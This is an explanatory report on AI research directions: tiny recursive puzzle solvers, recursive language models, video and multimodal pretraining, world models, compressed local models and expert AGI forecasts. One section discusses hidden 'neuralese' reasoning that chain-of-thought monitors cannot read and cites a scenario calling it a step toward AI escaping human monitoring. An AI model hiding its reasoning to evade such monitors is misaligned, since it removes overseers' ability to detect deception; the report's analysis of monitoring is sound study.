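The most striking claims for repeated computation involve networks thousands of times smaller than a chatbot. The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), or HRM, has 27 million parameters in two modules, one that updates quickly to handle details and one that updates slowly to handle the overall plan. Its developers trained it separately on very hard Sudoku puzzles, shortest paths through 30-by-30 mazes, and the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. Each task had only about 1,000 training examples, not counting altered copies. HRM scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, more than many commercial language models at the time.

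ARC Prize tested HRM's components in August 2025 and found that the two-module hierarchy made little difference. An ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well. Much more of the score came from an outer loop, in which the model repeatedly refines its last attempt, and from training on altered copies of the puzzles. ARC Prize also found that the model learned mainly from the example grids of the puzzles it was later tested on, and gained little from practising on others.

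The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) supports the first of these findings (Jolicoeur-Martineau, *Less is More*, 2025). It replaces the two modules with one two-layer network of 7 million parameters, and it scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The network keeps two lists of numbers, one for its current answer and one for its working. It updates the working several times using the puzzle and the current answer, then updates the answer once using the working (*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, 2026). With the settings for ARC, each cycle has four updates of the working and one of the answer. The network runs three cycles in a row, and does this up to 16 times (*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, 2026). Counting repeats, the computation therefore passes through up to 2 × 5 × 3 × 16 = 480 layers.

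These results show that a small network can carry out a long procedure, but they provide little evidence about general language ability. A network trained on Sudoku can't solve a maze. Every Sudoku follows the same few rules, has one right answer and fits on the same grid, so the network can use all its parameters for one procedure. Answering a question about a tenancy agreement requires knowledge of the language, the law and how landlords behave. At two bits per parameter, TRM could store less than 2 megabytes of facts.

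The comparison with language models was also uneven. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 were given each ARC puzzle for the first time in their prompt, while HRM and TRM had trained on its examples. Large models have since scored far higher on the same puzzles. The tiny models may still be useful as components, if a larger system can recognise a Sudoku-like problem and pass it to them.

### Reasoning that people can't read

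A person or another program can read a model's written chain of thought and look for signs of cheating or deception. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that developers adopted written reasoning to make models more capable, and that the safety benefit was a coincidence. A looped model does part of its reasoning in lists of thousands of numbers, which researchers can't yet reliably interpret. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, called this kind of reasoning "neuralese" and described it as a step towards AI that escapes human monitoring.

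How much of a model's reasoning becomes unreadable depends on how many steps it can take before it has to write something. Current frontier models have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten. Looping all of them twice would allow 200 layers of hidden work per token, so a model that needed thousands of steps would still have to write most of them down. The drop of 10 to 14 per cent in GLM-5.4's reasoning tokens suggests that only a small part of its reasoning has become hidden.

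A model that passed its state from one token to the next could reason for much longer without writing anything informative. Geiping and colleagues tried a mild form of this by starting each token from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers, and the model needed one or two fewer loops. If developers extended the method until models no longer needed to write out their reasoning, monitors would have no reasoning to read.

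Zhu and colleagues are more optimistic. Ouro can turn its state into a provisional answer after every loop, and they report that these answers are more closely tied to the final one than a written chain of thought is. That would help a monitor see when the model's answer changed, but not why, which someone looking for deception needs to know.

### Models that call themselves

Recursive language models avoid this problem because one call passes only text or program code to another. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab proposed them in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) as a way to handle inputs too long for a model to read well at once. A program stores the input as a variable in a Python session and shows the main model only the question. The main model then writes code to look at parts of the input, split it up and send the pieces to fresh copies of a model.

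Suppose a file contains 20,000 customer comments of 50 tokens each, or a million tokens, and the question is how many customers complained about the price. Searching for the word "price" would miss the people who wrote "what a rip-off". The main model prints a few lines to see the file's layout. It then writes code that cuts the file into 100 pieces, uses a separate model call to label the 200 comments in each piece, and adds up the results. Each call reads only 10,000 tokens, so the number of comparisons in each attention operation falls from 500 billion for one call reading the whole file to 100 × 50 million, or 5 billion, for all 100 calls combined.

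The saved labels also make it possible to answer harder questions, such as which pairs of comments make the same complaint. There are about 200 million pairs, but a few lines of code can compare their labels without calling a model again.

*Recursive Language Models* reports results on OOLONG, a test whose answers depend on nearly every line of the input. According to *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026), recursive language models still worked well on OOLONG at a million tokens, while models that read everything in one pass got much worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, calling itself repeatedly, beat the larger GPT-5 on difficult tests with long inputs, at a lower cost per question.

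Self-calling helps much less when the answer is in one place. On CodeQA, which asks questions about large collections of code, the model Qwen3-Coder did best when it could search the input with code but not call itself. The method also depends on the main model dividing the task sensibly. If it separates facts that belong together, short calls can't avoid the loss of accuracy on long inputs "entirely", despite the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

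An independent reproduction, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), found that accuracy fell when the copies could call further copies. Some of them stopped searching the text and supplied physical constants from memory instead. Others returned program code where the user expected an answer. A single question often took more than 700 seconds, because models made repeated calls to check simple sums and had no rule for when to stop.

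## Would training on images, video and action open a new source of progress?

Researchers hope that images, video and records of physical action can substitute for the text that developers are running short of, so that language models can keep improving as before. Villalobos and colleagues listed learning from fields with plentiful data among the possible ways around the shortage. Researchers also hope that models can learn things from these data that text conveys badly, such as how a full cup behaves when someone tilts it. So far, there is better evidence that models learn new skills from other data than that such data can replace text.

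### How a picture becomes tokens

A typical model shrinks a picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. Each square holds 588 numbers, three colour values for every pixel. The model converts these into a list of numbers as long as the one it uses for a word, then handles the square like any other token. A video becomes a series of such pictures, often one for each second. Many developers first pass each picture through a vision encoder, a separate network trained on images, so that the tokens describe what is in the picture and not just its colours.

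Developers usually build a multimodal model by attaching a vision encoder to a finished language model and training the combination on images with text. Native training instead starts from scratch with text and images together. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models with up to 4 billion active parameters to find out whether a separate encoder helps. They found that the encoder had no inherent advantage when everything was trained from scratch. Models without one did slightly better at small sizes and needed fewer parameters. Each tenfold increase in compute reduced loss by about 11 per cent, almost the same rate as in text-only models, so adding images didn't remove the diminishing returns of scaling.

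That comparison doesn't show whether a company that already has a good language model should start again. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta, found that models learned more from images introduced early in training. Models given images late relied too much on what they had learned from text, which the study calls "vision laziness". Such a model might call a banana yellow when the picture shows a green one.

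### Can video replace text?

If video could replace text, adding it to a fixed amount of text should make a model noticeably better at predicting text. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding raw video made the model very slightly better at predicting ordinary web text and slightly worse on a less familiar collection of notes. Adding 520 billion tokens of fresh text instead would have cut the penalty for finite data by about a fifth, according to either Chinchilla fit.

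Video did little harm either. Image captions did more, apparently because they are worded so differently from ordinary prose.

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that images with accompanying text can partly substitute for ordinary text. Its experiments added up to 75 billion tokens of this material to 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. With the largest addition, matching the loss of a text-only model took 17 per cent more compute. It would have taken 30 per cent more if the added tokens had been useless for predicting text.

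A follow-up experiment suggests that this effect came from the words rather than the images. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on the same mixture, but replaced every image with blank padding for one model in each pair. Within each pair, text-only loss differed by at most about 0.13 per cent, and the average difference was close to zero.

Developers can also train a finished language model on video. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B to predict the next visual token in 7 million YouTube clips, without captions or other text. They then gave this model and a copy of the original the same training in answering questions about images. The model trained on video scored 2.9 points higher on video tests and 5.1 points higher on image tests. It averaged 48.9 on text tests, against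 48.0 for the other model. Both models' scores in school mathematics fell sharply during the image training, by 18.6 points for the model trained on video and 23.5 for the other, so the video training seems to have reduced the loss.

The gains on images and video appeared within the first 30 per cent of the clips, or about 19 billion tokens, and then levelled off. A larger model might have kept learning, but this result weakens the case that more video alone will bring further progress.

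### Why an hour of video is worth so little text

Hwang and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion text tokens, 2.6 times the indexed web. Even if every video token were as useful as a text token, video would delay a data shortage by less than a year and a half at the rate training sets were growing.

Video tokens are also much less useful than text tokens for learning language. At one picture per second and 256 tokens per picture, an hour of video takes 921,600 tokens. If somebody talks throughout at 150 words a minute, the transcript takes about 12,000. Training on the pictures takes about 77 times as much compute as training on the words. In a filmed lecture, most of the extra tokens are repetitive, because the speaker and background barely change.

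Experiments on compressing video suggest how large this redundancy is. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) describes a method that removes 59 per cent of a video's tokens, about 11,400 on average, and adds 65 text tokens naming the objects that the removed tokens showed. *VQToken* (2025) reports that a small model's accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent when it used about 33 tokens instead of 23,328, or 0.14 per cent of the original number.

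These experiments exaggerate how much of a video is useless, because they test models with questions that can be answered in a few words. Answering "What is the woman holding?" takes far less detail than picking up the object, so most of the detail in a video may be valuable for training a robot even if a chatbot has no use for it.

Tong and colleagues found that as models grow, the optimal amount of visual training data rises faster than the optimal amount of text. At the rates they measured, going from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters would multiply the optimal ratio of visual data to text by 51. The two rates were closer in their mixture-of-experts models, where the same calculation gives a factor of about ten. Both figures are long extrapolations from small experiments.

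Scanned pages are a better prospect for improving language ability, because they contain a lot of text and little repetition. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) reports that training on pictures of document pages consistently beat training on the text extracted from the same pages. Extraction loses figures and layout and often garbles equations. Training on page images gets more out of existing documents but doesn't add new ones.

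### What models learn from pictures

The padding experiment also tested whether training with images helps a model solve problems that contain no images. In the largest pair of models, with 3 billion active parameters each, the model trained with images scored 44.3 per cent on 15 text-only tests of spatial reasoning, and the other scored 39.9 per cent. In one of these tests, the model has to give a sequence of moves that stacks a set of blocks in a given order. The model trained with images solved 27.6 per cent of these problems, compared with 21.0 per cent for the other.

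Model size affected the spatial score more than images did. Without any images, the score rose from 15.1 per cent for the smallest model to 39.9 per cent for the largest. The benefit of images varied across model sizes without a clear trend, and with only one pair of models at each size, chance may explain some of it. The result supports the idea that models learn transferable skills from images, but it doesn't rule out their learning the same skills from text.

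Tong and colleagues found stronger transfer from video to action. They trained a model to predict a moving robot's next view from four earlier pictures and a movement written as text. A planning program could then compare routes of eight moves and choose the one whose predicted final view looked most like the goal. Training on 50 billion tokens of this robot data plus 50 billion of ordinary video gave more accurate routes than training on 100 billion tokens of robot data alone. In another experiment, raising the share of robot data above 1 per cent of training brought almost no improvement. If this holds for harder tasks, developers could train robots mostly on cheap video and collect relatively little robot data.

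### Predicting less than the whole picture

Yann LeCun thinks models shouldn't learn by predicting words or pixels. He left Meta to build world models, his alternative to language models (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In a video of a car passing a tree on a windy day, the car's position a second later is fairly predictable, but the positions of the leaves aren't. A model trained to predict pixels has to use some of its capacity on the leaves.

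LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids this. An encoder turns the visible part of a video and a hidden part into separate lists of numbers. A predictor estimates the hidden part's list from the visible part's, and training reduces the distance between the estimate and the actual list. The encoder can omit the leaves because the model doesn't have to draw them. But training may settle on an encoder that gives every video the same list, which makes prediction perfect but useless. LeJEPA, a version that LeCun and Randall Balestriero introduced in November 2025, prevents this by requiring the lists to follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution that spreads evenly in every direction.

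The best-known robot result comes from LeCun's time at Meta. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. Given a picture of the desired result, the model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects, and it did so in two laboratories without training on the specific task. The most impressive part is how little robot video it needed, less than one hour for every 16,000 hours of internet video, although picking up and placing objects is among the simplest things a robot arm does.

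LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reported that the company had no product or research results at the time. LeCun and academic collaborators have since published several papers on the method, but it is unclear how much of this work is AMI's.

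One of these papers, from May 2026, proves that LeJEPA can recover the real quantities behind camera footage, such as an object's position and speed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) explains that the proof requires those quantities to follow a Gaussian distribution and the data to cover the possible situations evenly. In a simulation of an arm with two joints, the model recovered the joint angles accurately (R² of about 0.95) when the training data covered all positions evenly, but R² never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from an arm moving toward a goal. People usually act and film with some purpose, so internet video is unlikely to cover situations evenly. A companion paper tested current world models and found them brittle.

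By October, the method had improved considerably at control. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trained a single model to predict the next state and propose actions. The model succeeded at 89.7 per cent of planning tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, compared with 28.6 per cent for earlier JEPA models. On long tasks it succeeded only 46.2 per cent of the time, up from 10.9 per cent. At imitating demonstrations, it was only competitive with established methods.

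### Simulated worlds and real robots

Other researchers think that generating pixels works well enough. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), by Wiedemer and colleagues, tested Google's video generator Veo 3 on tasks it had not specifically trained for, such as tracing a path through a maze, by giving it pictures and instructions. They compare its range of abilities to that of early language models, which could do many jobs that had needed separate programs. However, a language model rewrites the user's request before Veo receives it, and they acknowledge that this model probably solved some of the tasks. Reasoning in video also takes a lot of computation. Each answer is an eight-second clip of 192 frames, or about 177 million pixels, while a written route through a small maze takes a few dozen words.

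An interactive world model generates video that responds to a user's actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, shown in August 2025, could keep a scene consistent for a few minutes while a user moved through it. Such models could let robots practise without breaking anything. But each frame depends on earlier generated frames, so mistakes can compound as they do in long written answers. A robot could also learn actions that work only because of errors in the simulation.

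The main alternative to JEPA in robotics is the vision-language-action model, which usually starts as an ordinary multimodal model and then learns to imitate demonstrations. It needs recordings of robots at work, which are scarce because people have never had a reason to put them on the internet. Spending more on robots could solve part of that problem. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record 7.3 million hours in a year, about seven times as much as the video used to train V-JEPA 2. But robots in one warehouse would mostly record the same few movements, and the transfer experiments suggest that varied data help more than additional data of one kind.

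Most of these systems are transformers, so progress in any of these directions would not by itself show that the transformer has reached its limits. V-JEPA 2 uses one to encode video, and Tong, Wu, Hwang and Shukor trained transformers on mixtures of words and images. LeCun mainly disagrees with the large laboratories about what a network should learn to predict. If he is right, developers may still use very large transformers to make those predictions.

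## Can small local models take over from large ones?

Advocates of small models expect phones and laptops to do much of the work that now goes to data centres. Small models have improved quickly. In June 2024, Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, slightly outscored the version of GPT-4 from a year earlier on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, about 67 times as many as Gemma 2.

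### How a small model catches up

Better training data and longer training each explain part of the improvement. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology pointed out that developers have been making models smaller but training them for longer. The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. With its original constants, it predicts a loss of 1.95 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's training set. It predicts 1.94 for Chinchilla, which is almost nine times as large but was trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens. The smaller model takes about 20 per cent more compute to train, but roughly a ninth as much to produce each answer.

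With the re-fitted constants, the small model has a higher loss than the large one, 2.02 against 1.97. More text of the same kind could not fully close the gap, because the small model's size alone keeps its loss at 1.99 or above.

Distillation trains a student model on the output of a stronger teacher model. The teacher can supply its probabilities for every possible next token, rather than only the token that came next, so the student also learns which wrong answers were nearly right. The teacher can also write worked answers for the student to imitate. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version it had trained on the output of its much larger R1 model, and that version scored 62 per cent. Some of the gain probably came from the new version reasoning at length before it answered.

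A model can learn from a copy of itself that is given more computing time, so the teacher doesn't have to be a larger model. Go programs learn this way when they play against themselves. The method works best where a program can check the answers.

Developers can also shrink a finished model by storing each weight (another word for a parameter) in fewer bits. The memory in gigabytes is the number of weights in billions, times the bits per weight, divided by eight:

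| Bits per weight | Memory for 27 billion weights |
|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB |
| 4 | 13.5 GB |
| 1.75 | 5.9 GB |
| 1.125 | 3.8 GB |

According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, a phone with 12 GB of memory lets one app use about 6 GB, so a 27-billion-parameter model fits only at about 1.75 bits per parameter or fewer. PrismML, a start-up that specialises in such compression, also says that a good 4-bit version takes 18 GB in practice, because developers usually keep some parts of the network at higher precision.

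PrismML gets below two bits per weight by allowing each weight only three values, −1, 0 and +1, and storing one 16-bit scaling factor for each group of weights. If the scaling factor is 0.03, for example, weights of 0.031, −0.027 and 0.002 become +1, −1 and 0. Three possible values take log₂ 3, or 1.585, bits per weight. In a group of 128 weights, the scaling factor adds 16/128, or 0.125, bits per weight, for a total of 1.71. Software that stores each weight in a full two bits, because that is simpler to read, needs about 7.2 GB for the same model.

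### Why memory sets the speed

To write one token, a chip has to read every weight that the model uses. When it serves a single user, the reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so the highest possible speed is roughly

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Apple's M4 Max chip can read 546 GB a second from memory. A 27-billion-parameter model that reads all its weights for each token could therefore generate at most 10 tokens a second at 16 bits per weight, 40 at 4 bits, and about 90 at 1.75 bits. Mixture-of-experts models can run faster because they read only the active weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up 15 GB at 4 bits but reads only 1.5 GB per token, so its limit is about 360 tokens a second.

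Compression speeds up models less in practice than this rule suggests. *Bonsai-27B for hipfire (.hfq)* reports that on one desktop machine, a 7.2 GB version of PrismML's model wrote 22 tokens a second and a 3.8 GB version wrote 28. Under the rule, the smaller version would be nearly twice as fast. Unpacking the weights and reading the stored keys and values also take time, and compressing the weights further doesn't reduce either.

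A data centre has a large advantage here, because it can read the weights once and use them for many customers' tokens. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) found that processing 64 requests together gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as processing them one at a time. A phone can seldom do this because it has only one user.

### The densing law

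In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao, Cai and colleagues tried to measure how fast small models are improving. They trained a family of reference models and estimated how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model's test scores. They called this the model's effective size, and divided it by the model's actual size to get its "capability density". A 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

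They did this for 29 open base models, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. In a later version of the law, the doubling time is about 3.5 months, which means the model size needed for a given score would fall to about one-eleventh each year.

The trend can't have continued at that rate for long. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) mentions a popular illustration of the law, that a 7-billion-parameter model of 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model of 2023. But a tenfold reduction in three years means a doubling time of about 11 months. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, a 56-million-parameter model would have been enough to match the 2023 model.

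The measure also counts longer training as higher density, because the effective size assumes that the reference model trained on one trillion tokens. A developer can raise a model's density by training it on ten trillion, but each further increase in data raises it less. Small developers also have a strong incentive to optimise for the five tests. The law shows that developers used parameters very wastefully in 2023, but it is much weaker evidence about how small a capable model can eventually be.

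### How long before a home computer catches up?

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a single gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, for example, scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent in December 2024.

Epoch AI warned that the delay may be longer in real use, because benchmarks tend to overstate how capable small models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports this for open models in general, finding them 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. Epoch AI has since found that the best open models of any size trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026. Most of those open models are far too big for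 a gaming card, so the delay for home users is presumably longer.

A one-year delay is substantial. At the recent pace, OpenAI's models improve slightly more on the ECI in a year than they did from GPT-4o to o1.

### What the 88.7 per cent covers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 local models on about a million single questions. Half came from real ChatGPT conversations and nearly all the rest from a collection of reasoning problems. Between them, the local models could answer 88.7 per cent of the questions. This is the study's best-known finding, but commentators often quote it as if one small model had done it.

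The 88.7 per cent figure counts a question as answered if any of the models got it right. To achieve this in practice, a user would need all the models and a way of knowing in advance which one to ask. This method overstates the local models' ability, especially on multiple-choice tests. On an exam with ten options per question, at least one of 20 models guessing at random would be right 88 per cent of the time.

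The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, scored 71.3 per cent. It counted as local because it uses fewer than 20 billion parameters per token, but all 120 billion have to fit in memory, which takes about 60 GB at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B, which could run on a phone, averaged about 50 per cent across the four sets of questions.

The standard for success in chat was also fairly lenient. A local model succeeded if another language model judged its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a strong open model but not the best available. The best local model met this standard on 89 per cent of chat requests, but it succeeded on only 65 per cent of the reasoning problems, which had reference answers. All the questions were single-turn, so the results do not cover longer tasks such as several hours of work on a computer.

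The improvement over time is more impressive. The best local model of 2023 answered 23 per cent of the questions, the best of 2024 answered 49 per cent, and the best of 2025 answered 71 per cent. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. But some of the improvement came from using more memory. The 2023 model fitted on a 24 GB card, while the 2025 model ran on a machine with up to 128 GB.

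### Phones and laptops in 2026

PrismML released two compressed versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B in July 2026. It published these scores from its own tests:

| | Original (54 GB) | Three-valued weights (5.9 GB) | Two-valued weights (3.9 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Programming | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
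| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| Average of 15 tests | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports that the smallest version of the model runs on an iPhone 17 Pro Max at about 11 tokens a second and uses 1 per cent of the battery for every 672 tokens. At those rates, an answer that needed 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 15 minutes and use about 15 per cent of the battery. The phone also slowed down slightly after about five minutes to avoid overheating.

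In September, PrismML compressed the newer Qwen3.8 27B to 5.9 GB. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* claims that the compressed model kept 98.2 per cent of the original's performance, compared with 95 per cent for the July version of the same size. If independent tests confirm this, a good laptop can now run a 27-billion-parameter model with little loss. Phones have less memory. Apple's most powerful model for phones needs 12 GB of memory, and its revamped Siri still sends complex requests to a data centre.

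### The argument for small models

Sara Hooker, who formerly led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. She notes, for example, that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B and that Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict pretraining loss but not performance on real tasks, a point Dubach highlights in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026). Hooker had already questioned whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024).

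Hooker's examples are good evidence against judging a model by its size, but only some of them count against scaling compute. BLOOM was trained on about 366 billion tokens, which by the usual approximation took 3.9 × 10^23 operations. Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23, so the smaller model used more training compute. Falcon 180B supports Hooker's case better, because it used roughly five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B and still did worse.

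Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argued in 2025 that much of what an agent does is narrow and repetitive, such as turning a request into a correctly formatted command. A small specialised model can do this work cheaply and reliably, they said, and the agent can call a large model for the rest. This is plausible, and it means small models could do much of an agent's work without matching large ones.

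### What small models still lack

Li tested whether models now need fewer parameters to store the same facts, as they do for other abilities. His 1,400 questions have answers that a model can't work out, such as the year in which an obscure museum opened. Across 100 open models, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which could easily be chance. If the densing law applied to facts, it would have risen by 1.29 points a month. Li is the sole author and works for a company, Pine AI, and nobody seems to have replicated his result yet. But the result fits earlier estimates that models store two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and it doesn't contradict Xiao and colleagues, whose tests depend much more on reasoning and programming.

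Low-bit storage tightens this limit. If a 27-billion-parameter model had learned two bits of facts per parameter, those facts would take up 6.75 GB, and no method could fit all of them into a 3.9 GB file. A local model can look facts up if it has a network connection or a stored reference work and can detect when it lacks the answer.

Long tasks are a more serious problem. PrismML says tool-use scores stay "within a few points" of the original model's, but the smallest version's score fell by 14 points. If a longer job consisted of ten tasks like those in the test, and one failure ruined it, the original model would finish 11 per cent of such jobs, the 5.9 GB version 5 per cent, and the 3.9 GB version under 2 per cent. Checks and second attempts would help all three, but compression does the most damage to the kind of work that PrismML hopes to move onto phones.

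Small models also depend on large ones as teachers, though it is hard to say how much. Xiao and colleagues found that models made by distillation or by pruning (removing parts of a larger network) usually had lower density than the models they came from. A distilled model can still be the best of its size, because its density is being compared with that of a larger, more expensive model. If companies stopped training larger models, small ones would keep improving for a while through better data and reinforcement learning. But they would have no stronger model to imitate, and their lag behind frontier models would shrink mainly because those models had stopped improving.

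So far, small models have mostly made existing AI abilities more widely available rather than extending them. The tiny puzzle solvers and the models that completed the million-move Tower of Hanoi by voting are exceptions, but only on narrow or carefully divided tasks.

### Cheaper ability and the demand for data centres

Using hosted models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which draws on records of what it cost to run benchmarks, estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold each year, the same range as Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. Part of the decline comes from better algorithms and hardware, and part from competition.

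These falling prices weaken the financial case for running a model on a phone. PrismML's model can write 67,000 tokens on a full battery. Buying that many at $1 per million would cost about 7 cents. Privacy, offline use and freedom from a supplier's rules are better reasons to use a local model.

The columnist Andy Kessler, whose Wall Street Journal article the Hindustan Times republished, expects local models to end the data-centre boom much as small computers ended the dominance of mainframes. He cites the 88.7 per cent figure without mentioning that it takes the best of many models. He also notes that if prices fall by 90 per cent, demand has to rise tenfold to keep revenue level. That is a risk for companies that have borrowed to build data centres. But Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens has recently been growing about tenfold a year, and its November 2026 overview of AI chips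 still describes demand as outstripping supply.

Moving most questions to local models could still leave most of the computation with large ones. Suppose that 99 of every 100 requests are simple questions that take 500 tokens each, and the other is a task for an AI agent that takes 500,000. Moving all the simple questions to phones would relieve the large models of 99 per cent of the requests but only 9 per cent of the tokens.

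Cloud companies can also use small models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a system that sent easy questions to small models on local machines and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. Even when the system chose correctly only 80 per cent of the time, it used 64 per cent less energy and cost 59 per cent less than sending everything to the large model. They attribute the savings mainly to the smaller models rather than the local hardware. In their tests, Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip got 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as Apple's M4 Max when each handled one request at a time.

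Local models are more likely to hurt the large AI laboratories by limiting how long they can charge for a new ability. If a comparable model can run on a gaming graphics card within a year or so, a company has about that long to recover what it spent developing the ability, unless customers keep paying for convenience or for the newest model. This makes very large training runs riskier investments, even if data centres stay fully used.

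The same delay affects who can use powerful AI. By late 2025, anyone with a $2,500 graphics card could run roughly what only the leading laboratories had offered 6 to 12 months earlier. A company can monitor its own service and withdraw a dangerous model, but it can't do either once people have downloaded the model. Laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute may also not cover a small model that has caught up with an older large one. The delay could become much longer, however, if Alibaba, DeepSeek and a few others stopped publishing their models' weights.

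## What do experts forecast for the next five to ten years?

Most published forecasts estimate when AI will be able to do people's work, whatever kind of model does it, so they allow for looped models, training on video and methods not yet invented. Forecasters' dates for a 50% chance range from 2027 to 2098, partly because they are answering different questions.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

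The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It asks the same questions of members of the public and of superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming this happens, the year they would expect it.

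The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, and their median year was 2047.

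The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, though newspapers tend to report such a result as "experts expect AGI in 2050". Someone who gave AGI only a 10 per cent chance before 2100 could also answer 2050. Multiplying the conditional chances by 0.8, the forecast chance that AGI arrives this century, gives an overall chance of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The overall chance reaches one half when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent, which is around 2057 if the probability grows evenly between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate, because the medians of separate questions needn't describe any one expert's view. Once AGI exists, the panel might also take a few years to agree that it does.

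Experts have also forecast a narrower measure, METR's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time. The median superforecaster put the even-odds date at 2028, and the median member of the public put it at 2037.

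The experts' median forecasts imply that progress toward that milestone will slow sharply after 2026. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. Growing from 3.4 to eight hours by some point in 2030 would mean doubling only every two and a half to three years. Either the typical expert expects this slowdown, or the panel's medians are inconsistent with each other. METR put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

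In the panel's first report, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked experts what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of that year. On average, experts thought that 23 per cent would choose rapid progress. The institute at first presented such shares as probabilities, but corrected the wording after readers objected. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario described very capable AI, so panelists who expected a plateau had no suitable option.

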